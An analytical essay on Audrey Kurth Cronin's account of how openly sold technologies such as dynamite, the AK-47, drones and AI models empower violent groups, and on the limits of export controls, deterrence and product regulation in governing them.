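# Audrey Kurth Cronin's proposals for governing open technologies

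## How ordinary technologies come to arm violent groups, in Cronin's account

Audrey Kurth Cronin is an American scholar of international security who has spent much of her career studying terrorism. She advised the US Congress on terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, taught at the National War College, and since January 2023 has directed what is now the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy and Technology. Her book *Power to the People* (2020), which sets out the history behind her policy proposals, argues that inventions anyone can buy have repeatedly given individuals and small groups a capacity for violence that used to belong to states. She calls this shift lethal empowerment, and she thinks governments misread it because they still rely on ideas from the nuclear age.

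### Open and closed innovation

Cronin distinguishes two ways that technologies develop. In closed innovation, states or scientific elites restrict access through secrecy, security clearances, patents and high costs. Cronin (2020) gives nuclear weapons, battleships, jet fighters and radar as examples in *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, an article for the US Army War College's journal. In open innovation, commerce sets the direction, and members of the public can buy the product, modify it and find new uses for it. They don't need to understand how it works, just as someone can steer a small drone with a phone without knowing how either device works.

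Cronin prefers to call open technologies "multiuse" rather than "dual-use", the term officials use for technology with both military and civilian applications, because the users now range from professionals and hobbyists to ordinary consumers. She also describes these technologies as diffusing, as the telegraph and the automobile did, whereas weapons proliferate from state to state and governments track them.

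Cronin sees the twentieth century, with its huge secret weapons programmes, as the exception. She finds the closest precedent for the present in the late nineteenth century, when Guglielmo Marconi built a radio in his attic, the Wright brothers designed an aeroplane in their workshop, and Alfred Nobel experimented with nitroglycerine in a shed behind the family home. Each invention cost less than $1,000 and none came out of a government programme, but armies came to depend on all of them.

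Cronin dates the current open period to 1993 and describes it as a deliberate American choice. After the Cold War, the US government moved research money and tax incentives from defence to civilian industry. Companies then built on decades of public research. The military network ARPANET became the internet, taxpayers had paid for the Global Positioning System, and a National Science Foundation grant supported the early work on Google's search engine. Military planners kept assuming that the United States would dominate information technology on the battlefield. In Cronin's view, the new commercial policy gave rivals and adversaries as much access to advanced technology as America and its allies had.

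The year is better understood as the date of a policy than as the beginning of openness, since Cronin's own examples of tinkerers include people who customised the Apple I and Apple II, home computers of the 1970s. In the 1990s, the market changed in scale and in its reach across borders.

Cronin compares AI with the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that produced the nuclear bomb in 1945, to show how far research leadership has moved from government to private companies. Physicists such as J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi left universities to join the project, partly because the government was doing the most advanced work. When Cronin wrote about AI in 2020, private companies led the research, chiefly Microsoft, IBM, Facebook, Amazon, Apple and Google's parent, Alphabet. The Pentagon had only recently set up its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and she put the commercial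 lead at ten years. In 2017, Google had announced an AI institute in Beijing.

This comparison covers who runs the research but doesn't address who can access the results. A company can restrict access too, and the same article describes technology companies as centralising power. Cronin does not sort AI models by this test, but one could. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, fits her idea of open innovation closely. A model that a company rents out from its own servers fits only in part, because the public can use it and find new purposes for it, but the owner can still change the terms or cut people off.

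### The traits of a technology that spreads to violent groups

Openness alone does not single out the dangerous inventions, since most things on sale never become weapons. Cronin therefore lists a dozen traits that the likely candidates share, and later uses the list as a forecasting tool. Hammes (2020), in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, and the physicist Ruth Howes, in her review *Power to the People*, both set it out. Such a technology is

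- accessible, cheap and simple to use;
- transportable, concealable and effective;
- multiuse, no longer cutting-edge, and easy to buy off the shelf;
- part of a cluster of new technologies that strengthen one another;
- symbolically resonant, so that its image carries a message beyond the damage it does;
- open to uses nobody expected.

The requirement that a technology not be cutting-edge exists because violent groups rarely have the money or laboratories to develop anything complex. Instead, as Stiles (2023) explains in *SWJ Book Review − Power to the People*, they steal or buy things that have been around for a while, or find a new use for them. The hijackers of September 2001 did this with airliners.

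In her book, Cronin illustrates what she means by a cluster with a drone that University of Virginia students 3D-printed and navigated with an Android phone. Building it took about thirty hours and cost less than $2,500, and a video of it spread worldwide. The printer, the phone and the video site were all ordinary products, but together they let the students build and publicize an aircraft that could carry mail or, as Cronin points out, an explosive.

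Deborah Avant, a political scientist, objects that almost all of these traits also make a technology good for beneficial uses (Law, Avant and colleagues, *Roundtable XII-14*, 2021, a set of reviews with a reply from Cronin). She is right, and this limits the list's usefulness. An analyst can use it to identify products a violent group could easily take up, but it doesn't cover how many people want to hurt anyone.

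### Dynamite

Nobel patented dynamite in 1867. He wanted an explosive more powerful than gunpowder and safer than nitroglycerine. His customers were in mining, construction and the railways. He tried to control production with patents and his own factories, but imitators mixed nitroglycerine with other stabilisers and sold their own versions. Boyd Brown, another contributor to the roundtable that Law and colleagues published, quotes Cronin's count of as many as 125 varieties. Governments were slow to restrict a product their industries wanted so badly. Cronin notes that a pound of dynamite sold for 36 cents in Oregon.

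Armies had less use for dynamite because they wanted explosives for long-range artillery, and it was too shattering and unstable for that. This left revolutionaries, who had no bureaucracy to slow their experiments, to develop small bombs that one person could carry. In 1881 the Russian group Narodnaya Volya, or People's Will, assassinated Tsar Alexander II. Irish nationalists and the international anarchist movement took up dynamite too. Cronin's account of this wave runs from 1867 to 1934 and covers bombings in 52 countries, a figure Matthew Ormsbee repeats in his *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review of *Power to the People*. The bombings killed or injured thousands of people.

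Cronin offers two pieces of quantitative evidence that supply mattered. Attacks rose as the price of dynamite fell, and they clustered near the factories that made explosives. Hammes reports that the vast majority of the 1,291 bombings in Cronin's data took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory, and Stiles reports that most of those in Europe took place within 200 miles of one.

Both numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Prices fell in the same decades that the anarchist movement grew, cities filled and newspapers multiplied, and any two things that trend over the same period will correlate. A circle with a radius of 150 miles covers about 70,000 square miles, more than England and Wales together, so a bomber in industrial Europe would have had trouble finding a target farther than that from a factory. Factories also stood near mines, railways and big towns, which had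 labour conflicts of their own. The pattern fits Cronin's account, but it would probably appear even if the supply of dynamite had done little to raise the number of attacks.

In Cronin's account, communications added to dynamite's effect. Undersea telegraph cables carried news of "dynamitings" between continents, mass-market newspapers printed the details, and anarchist papers and pamphlets spread the cause. Hammes describes the result as a feedback loop in which disruptive bombings drew people to anarchism, and the new recruits carried out more bombings with better tactics.

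### The Kalashnikov

Her other historical case, the AK-47, began as a closed innovation. The Soviet army adopted Mikhail Kalashnikov's assault rifle in the late 1940s, and Stalin kept it secret because he believed it gave his forces an advantage. The Soviet Union armed North Korea for the Korean War but did not supply the rifle. It became known worldwide during the Hungarian uprising of 1956, when newspapers printed a photograph of an insurgent holding one.

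Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, turned the rifle into an export. The ruble had no value abroad, so Kalashnikovs served, in Cronin's description, as a kind of Soviet currency for buying influence. Factories opened in China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany, and Yugoslavia copied the design without permission. The rifle suited irregular fighters very well because it was short, light and hard to break, and an untrained conscript could quickly learn to strip and reassemble it. It also became an emblem, and appears on the flags of Mozambique and Hezbollah. In her reply in the roundtable by Law and colleagues, Cronin says Kalashnikovs have spread five to ten times as widely as the next most common family of rifles, the American M-16.

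The rifle reached rebels differently than dynamite did. Governments made it, gave it away, and licensed or tolerated its manufacture for political reasons, and commercial tinkering had little to do with it. The case supports the list of traits much more than it supports the idea that open innovation is what arms violent groups.

To gauge the consequences, Cronin uses the Correlates of War project, a long-running academic dataset on armed conflict. Rebels won 34.9 percent of the time between 1900 and 1949, she writes, and 55 percent after 1950. She cautions that the Kalashnikov is not the only reason for the increase, but writes that its worldwide availability "seems to be an important element".

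### Does easier access cause the violence?

In his review of *Power to the People*, the legal scholar Luigi Lonardo (2021) found the history engaging and liked Cronin's policy ideas, but judged that she implied the causal link from accessibility to violence without spelling it out. This omission matters for policy because restricting access should reduce violence if access drives it, but if access mostly determines which weapon people use, a restriction may only send them to another one.

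The Kalashnikov figures are the easiest to check, because the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft had already studied wars between very unequal opponents, largely with Correlates of War data. In his book, Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars*, he traces the outcomes back to 1800:

| Period | Wars between unequal sides | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
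| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

His figure for 1900–1949 is identical to Cronin's, which suggests that they used the same set of wars. If so, the winners include weaker parties in general, not only rebels. The weaker side had also been doing better for a century before the Kalashnikov came into use. Its share of victories rose by about 14 percentage points from the late nineteenth century to the early twentieth, and by about 16 points in the half-century after that. The rifle cannot have started this trend, and there is little sign that the trend sped up because of it. The last increase amounts to seven more victories in 43 wars, and some of the wars after 1950 took place before the Soviet Union began to export the weapon.

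Arreguín-Toft's earlier article, *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), treats the spread of modern small arms as one of several competing explanations for the same numbers. On this explanation, better rifles in poor countries made conquest and occupation no longer worthwhile. Another is that nationalism made people more willing to die for self-determination after 1945. Arreguín-Toft himself argues that strong powers lose when they choose the wrong strategy for the enemy's way of fighting. In the book, he concedes that the spread of arms explains the trend well but does not clearly explain why strong powers lose at all. These alternatives are compatible with Cronin's cautious wording, but not with a stronger claim that the rifle changed who wins wars.

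The evidence on dynamite is more mixed. The idea of spectacular violence as propaganda came before dynamite did. Cronin herself traces "propaganda of the deed" to an Italian revolutionary writing in 1857, ten years before Nobel's patent. Radicals already had the hand-thrown Orsini bomb, which dates from the 1850s, and kept using versions of it after dynamite arrived. Several of the best-known killings of the period involved no explosives. An anarchist stabbed the French president Sadi Carnot in 1894, another shot US President William McKinley in 1901, and Archduke Franz Ferdinand was shot dead in 1914. After the American Civil War, the Ku Klux Klan and other white supremacists used lynching, which required no new technology. Randall Law, who introduces the roundtable by Law and colleagues, considers theirs the largest terrorist campaign of the century and says that the scheme of historical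 "waves" Cronin borrows leaves it out.

The way the bombings ended supports the same conclusion. Jensen (2009), in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s*, asks why anarchist terrorism had declined in some countries and not in others before the First World War. He finds that the best explanation is economic, social and political conditions, together with governments' efforts to play down the anarchists' importance. Hammes credits regulation with much of the decline in Europe, but says that in the United States, which failed to regulate, the bombings continued until the country dealt with their social causes. If he is right, the American bombings stopped while dynamite was still easy to get.

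Cronin has a partial answer to Lonardo's objection. When Avant asked why the book concentrated on these two weapons, Cronin replied that she had deliberately picked standout cases, and had also examined why rival explosives such as guncotton, gelignite and ballistite failed to catch on. These rivals are the closest thing in the book to a control group, since the same bombers could in principle have chosen any of them. The comparison helps explain why they preferred dynamite, but it cannot explain why so many people wanted a bomb in the first place, so that part of Lonardo's objection remains unanswered.

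Ormsbee, in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, raises another doubt about whether the lesson applies to digital products. Dynamite is made to blast and rifles to kill, so it is unsurprising that violent people wanted them, but phones and social networks are made for neither purpose. Cronin, however, makes a different kind of claim about digital tools, that they matter because they help small groups recruit, coordinate and strike from further away.

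The evidence is direct for drones but weaker for recruitment. Hammes recounts that in 2017 the Islamic State flew 70 missions in 24 hours with commercial and homemade drones and almost stopped Iraqi forces from moving. Cronin describes how the group used social media to draw more than 40,000 members, but she also describes a recruiter who spent up to seven hours a day on Skype with one young woman. Jennifer Spindel, a reviewer in the roundtable by Law and colleagues, sees that much labour as a reason to doubt that digital technology will sharply raise the number of people who join.

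## Why controls built for scarce weapons fit open technologies poorly

Governments have two established ways to keep dangerous weapons from spreading, and both work best on weapons that are hard to make. In arms control, states agree to limit what they build, hold or pass on. National export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending listed goods or technical knowledge abroad, and allied governments often coordinate their lists.

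Cronin says little about export controls by name. She doesn't mention them in her 2020 article on strategic surprise or in *United States and China are taking opposite approaches to AI* (2023), which calls for domestic regulation of AI. In the abstract of *Power to the People*, she says only that states have tried to stem the flow of weapons to individuals and groups, and that "their efforts are failing". But her distinction between open and closed innovation implies a case against relying on export controls.

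### What a control regime needs

A refusal to sell matters only if the buyer can't go elsewhere, so controls work only when there are few producers. Nuclear weapons meet this condition because they take rare materials, specialised expertise and years of government money. Open innovation creates many producers, since companies compete to sell the product everywhere and imitators copy whatever sells. The condition holds less well than it used to even for advanced technology that only states and large firms can develop. The Washington security think tank CNAS (2020) points out that the United States no longer dominates global research and development, so an American refusal now denies a buyer less.

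Officials also have to know which goods to stop. The Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind most American export controls, authorises controls on dual-use technologies, and *AI Export Controls* (Cremean 2026) counts commercial AI among them. The term "dual-use" implies that officials can tell military buyers from civilian ones, which is much harder in a multiuse market. Cronin's *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* counts four kinds of users in such a market instead of two. The same drone can film a wedding or carry a grenade, so officials can't use technical specifications to separate those uses.

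Control lists are also slow. CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies catastrophic risks, estimates in its *Advice to the US Dept of Commerce* that it can take up to four years to agree on international controls after an emerging technology is identified. It recommends listing only the narrowest band of technology that the United States can be sure it will have, and other countries will lack, for that long.

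Controls also depend on transfers that someone can trace. This is the practical difference between what Cronin calls the proliferation of nuclear weapons and the diffusion of open technologies. A government can watch for the steps in proliferation, such as a shipment of centrifuges or a new enrichment plant. But open technologies spread through thousands of retail sales and copies, and stopping any one of them achieves almost nothing.

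Knowledge was already hard to control under the older regimes. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier states to restrict missile exports, covers technical data and assistance as well as hardware, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls its recommendations on data and assistance brief and often ineffective. In principle, 3D printing could let a buyer obtain a controlled component as a digital file and print it. A workshop report from the Stanley Center, a policy organisation, described that danger as mostly theoretical for nuclear weapons.

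Some open products are easier to trace than dynamite was. In the roundtable by Law and colleagues, Spindel points to drones made by the Chinese company DJI, which sent location data back to the manufacturer at every launch. Nobel had no way of learning who used his dynamite. But such data goes to the company, so a government can use it only if the company cooperates or the law compels it to.

Finally, treaties need parties that can keep them. A state has territory, facilities that inspectors can visit, and a good deal to lose, while a group of six people has none of these. Nor can anyone negotiate with a buyer who hasn't yet decided to become violent.

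### Deterrence is still necessary but not enough

Deterrence, the threat of retaliation severe enough that an enemy chooses not to attack, has a similar limitation. Cronin calls nuclear deterrence "crucial" for managing nuclear weapons but "insufficient" against the newer technologies. She argues that professional armies are becoming hard to tell apart from proxies, and that hacking, economic espionage and intelligence theft do cumulative damage while staying below the level of war. A government can't credibly threaten a major reprisal for each small act, and it may not know whom to threaten.

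Cronin's claim is modest. She wants to keep deterrence between nuclear states, and her argument doesn't show that individuals can't be deterred. Criminal law tries to deter them, but the threat of prosecution has less effect on people who expect to die in the attack or escape identification.

### How governments brought explosives under control

Dynamite is a good test of the argument because private and public controls both had decades to work. Nobel's patents failed to stop imitators, and governments were slow to step in because industry wanted dynamite. Cronin, whom Brown quotes in the roundtable by Law and colleagues, explains that a technology is difficult to control when it has good uses and "stands to make many people lots of money".

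Britain acted earlier than this suggests. Its first Explosives Act, in 1875, regulated the production and sale of gunpowder and dynamite only eight years after Nobel's patent. Vivian Majendie, a former artillery officer, advised on the wording, as The Conversation's *The first bomb disposal expert* recounts. The Act did not prevent the Fenians, Irish nationalists based in the United States, from bombing Britain in the 1880s. A national law on sales could do little against a campaign organised and financed abroad.

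Parliament then turned from controlling supply to punishing intent. The Irish Statute Book's *Explosive Substances Act, 1883* made it a crime to make or possess explosives in order to endanger life or property, whether or not a bomb went off. It also applied to British subjects overseas. Jensen lists laws against the criminal use of explosives in Germany (1884), Austria (1885), Belgium (1886) and Switzerland (1894).

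These dates complicate Hammes's claim that regulation reduced the bombings in Europe. Jensen describes the 1890s as far more violent than the 1880s, and Belgium had anarchist bombings in that decade despite its 1886 law. Britain largely escaped anarchist terrorism in the 1890s, which Jensen partly credits to its explosives laws and the Special Branch, a police unit created to deal with the Fenians. But he gives more weight to Britain's stable institutions and, above all, its labour movement, which had more than twice as many union members as Germany's and four times as many as France's.

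Police forces also learned to track people instead of explosives. In the mid-1890s, France, Italy, Austria-Hungary and the German states signed bilateral agreements to exchange information on anarchists. At an international conference in Rome in 1898, police officials agreed in secret meetings to share more, and the conference promoted a standard method for describing suspects' faces. Sir Howard Vincent, the British delegate who started the secret meetings, said the conference had prevented anarchist attacks for a year and a half, but he was not a neutral judge, and no one can check the claim now. Jensen concludes that careful intelligence work could help, while heavy-handed repression made the violence worse.

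The effect of any one law is hard to isolate, partly because the numbers are small. Jensen counts at least 160 people killed and about 500 injured by anarchists outside Russia between 1880 and 1914, including in shootings and stabbings. A law that prevented a quarter of the bombings in one country would barely show in these totals.

The US Department of Justice's *Federal Explosives Statutes* describes a system of licences, with penalties for false statements and for failing to report a theft. Congress added the criminal provisions in response to the "bombing outrages" of the late 1960s. By then the anarchist bombings had been over for a generation, so the rules cannot have ended them.

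The later laws did show that a government can regulate a product with many ordinary users without taking it off the market. Mines and quarries kept their explosives, while a bomber had to deal with a licensed seller, lie on a form or steal. This qualifies the idea that open technologies are beyond control. But such regulation depends on explosives being used up. Each new bomb requires another purchase, theft or risky homemade batch, which gives the police another chance to notice.

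### The Kalashnikov and state supply

Traditional controls were better suited to the AK-47. The rifle stayed out of foreign hands while Stalin kept it secret, and spread after Khrushchev decided to export it. In the early 1950s only one state produced it, it was easy to recognise, and its likely recipients were governments, so an agreement to limit transfers could have specified what it covered and whom it bound. The obstacle was that Moscow gained influence by giving the rifles away.

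Yugoslavia's unauthorised copy shows that Soviet restraint would have had limited effect, since any country with a competent arms industry could take apart a captured rifle and reproduce it. Restraint might still have meant fewer factories and fewer rifles. Hammes notes that once the factories were running, tens of thousands of Kalashnikovs reached legal, semi-legal and black markets. The rifles last for decades, so each can be used in many wars. Controlling supply would have been most useful before the first transfers, when the consequences were hardest to foresee.

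### Chips and downloaded models

In AI, the two main ingredients fall on opposite sides of Cronin's divide, though she hasn't drawn this comparison herself.

| What controls need | Advanced AI chips | A model anyone can download |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | A few firms design them, and fewer can manufacture them | Anyone with a copy can make another |
| Identifiable goods | A physical product with measurable performance | A file that users can alter and put to almost any purpose |
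| Traceable transfers | Shipments to large, visible data centres | Copies that cross borders without a customs record |
| States as parties | Mostly corporate buyers, whom governments can license | Anyone with suitable hardware |

Cronin noted in 2023 that relatively few companies held the leading models because computing power was expensive. American export policy exploits this scarcity of computing power.

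Even chips have become harder to control, because a company can rent computing power over the internet without importing a chip. Chinese laboratories used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres this way. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 addresses the practice. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The regulator now has to check who is using the chips as well as where they are. This is harder than checking a shipment, but it is feasible because data centres are large and have owners.

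Downloadable models give regulators much less to control. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026).

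By exempting published technology, Beijing accepts what no government could change, since copies are already on other people's computers. The simplified licensing is a policy choice, because Beijing could in principle block the release of a new model, much as Stalin withheld the rifle. Instead, the draft makes open release easier. The ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that preventing misuse is one of its aims.

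In the United States, by contrast, the worry is about American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models. The Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the practice on November 20, 2026. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the examples. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

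Those recommendations start from the fact that the models have already spread. A procurement ban can keep a particular model out of a power company's control room, because the government has leverage over the company, but it doesn't stop a private individual from downloading the same file. More American open models would reduce dependence on China, but they would also add to the supply of capable AI that anyone can alter, including by removing the developer's safeguards.

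### Does delay buy enough time?

Controls can still be worthwhile if they hold back a dangerous capability for only a few years, because governments and companies can use the time to prepare. *Strategic Trade Controls and Emerging Tech* (2023), a University of Maryland study, found that efforts to deny dual-use technology "slowed but rarely stopped" determined buyers. That could count as a success if the goal is only delay, but the study also found that denial spurred countries to develop their own technology.

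The Cold War offers only weak evidence that technology controls work. Soviet industry fell far behind while CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated technology controls against the Soviet bloc, was operating. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) cites a 1986 CIA estimate that Soviet semiconductors trailed American ones by eight to nine years. But the CIA judged export controls only "possibly" a factor, and put more of the blame on Soviet production and management. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, find that CoCom failed to keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, and consider the present controls on China similarly porous. They also warn that such regimes expand over time, which weakens enforcement and tempts members to defect.

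Open-weight AI leaves little time for controls to take effect. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trail the strongest public closed models by some months and the unreleased models inside the leading American laboratories by more. In 2023 Cronin described the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot as years behind ChatGPT. The gap has since narrowed despite American chip controls, though Chinese laboratories might have caught up sooner without them. An international control list that takes up to four years to agree would arrive several generations of models too late.

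A lag of months also matters more in a contest between states than for the violence that concerns Cronin. She argues that violent groups adopt technology that is no longer cutting-edge. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* likewise predicts that terrorists will rely on commercial models and open-source tools, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Such a group needs only a model that is good enough for its purpose, and once that model can be downloaded, it remains available.

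Chip controls can still delay the release of open models. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas access to Nvidia chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times (2026), *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. That suggests a delay of roughly half a year per release. The delay is useful if defenders use it well, for instance by using a stronger closed model to find and repair software flaws that the next open one could be used to exploit. It is far less useful if nobody has planned for it or if another developer releases an equivalent model in the meantime. If American companies released the open models that the House chairs want, slowing Moonshot might preserve an American lead over China, but it would do little to keep the same capability from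 a violent group.

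## Making companies and designers responsible for misuse

Governments have trouble controlling who gets an open technology once it is on sale. The company that makes it can act earlier, by changing the design for every buyer. Cronin wants companies to think about misuse when they design their products, and she wants governments to regulate the riskiest ones.

In her 2020 article, Cronin urges Microsoft, Google and Facebook to remember how often people have used brilliant inventions in ways the inventors never intended. She writes that most of the companies' employees sincerely want to serve the public good, and she rejects coercing firms into military work, which Russia and China do. But she worries about competition. Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI in July 2019, Google owned the AI laboratory DeepMind, and Amazon was competing too. She warns that without clear ethical principles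 and restraints, American companies are as likely as the American military to accidentally start an arms race "where humanity loses".

Ormsbee argues in Strategic Studies Quarterly that today's developers are more accountable than Nobel and other earlier inventors were, because they should foresee misuse and their users expect them to fix flaws and ban abusers.

Ormsbee is right that a modern seller can do more. A software company can change its product overnight, while Nobel could not alter dynamite he had already sold. But Ormsbee is describing accountability to users. A user who plans to hurt someone won't complain about weak safeguards, and the victim may never have been a customer.

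Cronin also worries about companies' power to change a product after sale. In the roundtable by Law and colleagues, she describes a "new feudalism" in which companies keep ownership of the software inside the things people buy and use their connection to those products to collect data. The same connection lets a company repair a dangerous flaw, but any rule that relies on it gives more power to firms she already considers too powerful.

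In the abstract of her 2023 paper *How Private Tech Companies Are Reshaping Great Power Competition*, which appears on her ExpertFile profile, Cronin calls Alphabet, Amazon, Tencent and other large firms geopolitical actors with more resources and power than most nation-states. She thinks they may decide the contest between China, Russia and the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise finds that private firms manage, and sometimes dominate, the digital infrastructure that militaries use.

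SpaceX tried to limit the Ukrainian military's offensive use of Starlink, its satellite internet service, so a private company was setting terms for a country at war. Ukrainian ground forces reported only minor disruptions, according to Cronin's *Open Source Technology and Public-Private Innovation* (2023). Cronin also praises the Ukrainians there for turning hobby drones and phone apps into military tools. A design that reliably blocked such improvisation would have hindered them as well as terrorists.

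### The measures Cronin names

Cronin's 2020 article lists the regulations she has in mind in a single sentence. She doesn't explain how each would reduce violence, but the likely connections are fairly clear:

- Security standards for internet-connected devices would make it harder for attackers to take over cameras, cars or medical equipment.
- Privacy standards would leave less information in circulation about where a potential victim lives and travels.
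- A legal structure for personal data rights would let people limit the profiling that helps propagandists choose whom to approach.
- Protection against the wholesale hacking of databases would keep large collections of personal records away from blackmailers and foreign spies.
- Greater resilience to online psychological operations would make manipulation less effective.

Cronin calls this work as much a national security imperative as a law enforcement challenge. Ormsbee wanted Cronin's book to offer actionable recommendations, though, and found that it lost focus in its last three chapters. Ruth Howes, who reviewed it for the American Physical Society, called the concluding chapter on strategy its weakest part. The 2020 list is also hard to act on because it doesn't name an agency to write the standards, a deadline for meeting them or a penalty for ignoring them.

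Cronin's ideas are practical enough. Since 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has given people rights over their personal data and required companies to report many data breaches within 72 hours. Her list is better read as an agenda for legislators than as proposals ready for a vote.

### Who will pay for protection?

Companies would need less regulation if protecting against misuse earned them money, but Cronin's 2020 article doesn't make a business case for it. She does suggest offsetting innovators' economic risk, but to draw them into work for the military.

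The profit motive works best when the buyer is the one at risk, as when a bank pays for software that keeps thieves out of its accounts. Some firms also sell protection to technology companies. Cinder, for example, provides safety infrastructure to AI developers. Its co-founder argues in War on the Rocks that those developers should monitor their models for terrorist misuse, and discloses a commercial interest in the matter.

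Market pressure works badly when someone other than the buyer suffers the harm. In 2016 malicious software called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices, largely by trying factory-set passwords. Attackers used some of them to overwhelm Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic, and many people lost access to Twitter and Netflix. Because the cameras kept working, their owners had little reason to pay extra for a secure model, which left manufacturers with little incentive to build one.

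The security expert Schneier makes a similar diagnosis in *Entries Tagged "Twitter"* of an attack in which hackers took over the accounts of well-known Twitter users. He writes that Twitter had plenty of security technology available and that the problem was economic. He wants regulators to make such companies spend more on security and to reduce their monopoly power, which goes beyond anything on Cronin's list.

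Timing can lower the cost of secure equipment. In July 2025 Cronin described the energy construction needed for AI as "a once-in-a-generation opportunity to replace vulnerable legacy systems" (quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *Audrey Kurth Cronin*). A utility already buying new equipment can choose a secure version for much less than it would cost to replace working equipment early. But the utility still has to want the secure version, or a regulator has to require it.

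A report that CMIST, Cronin's institute, lists among its recent work shows how such a requirement might stay narrow. It recommends securing the software, firmware and remote access that control the power grid, because inert physical parts carry no cyber risk of their own. It warns that banning whole categories of technology could stall the expansion.

### Europe's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force on December 10, 2024, is the fullest version of Cronin's first measure. It covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. Its main duties fall on manufacturers, who must assess a product's security risks during design, ship it without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, and list its software components. They must then provide security updates for as long as they expect people to use the product,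 normally at least five years.

The reporting duties took effect on September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. The design requirements apply from December 11, 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a firm with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €250 million.

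Manufacturers pay the compliance costs first and will probably pass some of them on to buyers. In its 2022 proposal, the European Commission estimated total compliance costs at up to about €29 billion, or roughly 2 percent of the market's €1,485 billion turnover. It expected the law to reduce the cost of security incidents to companies by between €180 billion and €290 billion a year. The Commission was arguing for its own bill, and nobody can check the savings until the design rules have been in force for some time.

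Several features reduce the burden on small producers and makers of low-risk products. The Commission expected that manufacturers could assess their own compliance for about 90 percent of products, with stricter procedures for goods such as firewalls. Free software that nobody sells is largely exempt. Organisations that support open-source projects have lighter duties and face no fines.

The Act would have made it much harder for Mirai to infect devices, but it does far less to stop owners with bad intentions. Owners can decline automatic updates or install their own software, and the design requirements do not apply to most devices sold before the deadline. A more basic limit is that the law protects products from attackers, so it does not prevent a buyer from using a secure drone to drop a grenade.

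### Location limits in DJI's drones

Preventing misuse by the buyer requires a different kind of design. DJI, which dominates the consumer drone market, began adding no-fly zones to its aircraft in 2013. The software compared the drone's satellite position with a stored map and kept it from taking off inside a prohibited zone or stopped it at the edge. Pilots with a legitimate reason to fly there could apply to DJI to unlock the area.

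In early 2017, while Islamic State was using drones against Iraqi troops, DJI added much of Iraq and Syria to its map of prohibited zones. The restriction probably inconvenienced some fighters, but it had no effect on the group's homemade aircraft. A Russian company, CopterSafe, also sold modifications that disabled the limits on DJI models, and a drone without a satellite signal cannot detect that it is inside a prohibited zone.

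Honest users bore much of the burden, because a surveyor or a fire department had to request permission from DJI and wait for it, even when the aviation authorities had already approved the flight. DJI had to keep the maps current and review the requests.

In January 2025 DJI removed most of these barriers in the United States. Its apps now show the Federal Aviation Administration's own zones, and pilots who enter one get a warning they can dismiss. DJI said that the operator is responsible, and noted that drones now broadcast an identification signal that lets the authorities find the pilot. It had made a similar change in much of Europe a year earlier and reported no evidence of greater risk. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, disagreed and expected the change to matter a great deal for pilots who know little about airspace rules.

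As Schulman's objection shows, the limits had mostly protected people from careless hobbyists, who would never modify a drone but might easily ignore a warning. A skilled attacker could defeat the old system anyway. The limits helped prevent accidents and impulsive misuse, and removing them shifted part of the burden from pilots to the police and the public. DJI could remove them because American law had never required the company to install them.

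### Can governments regulate without strangling innovation?

Cronin argues that regulation is not strangulation. In the roundtable by Law and colleagues, Deborah Avant agrees but finds this insufficient. Cronin admits that policymakers lack technical skill, and Avant asks how they can write rules for a fast-changing technology without blocking its good uses. She adds that a bad rule can push well-meaning people into breaking the law, and gives the example of Edward Snowden, who leaked secret documents because he questioned the legitimacy of his government's actions.

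Avant's second criticism is that Cronin mentions the responsibilities of companies but relies on the state to control them. Narrow interests can capture a regulator, and governments misuse technology too. Avant wants more attention to bodies such as the Global Network Initiative, in which companies, civil society groups and academics work together to limit repression and violence online. She also mentions Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto that exposes the use of technology against people's rights. She thinks state action is more likely to be productive when businesses and civil society also commit to public goals.

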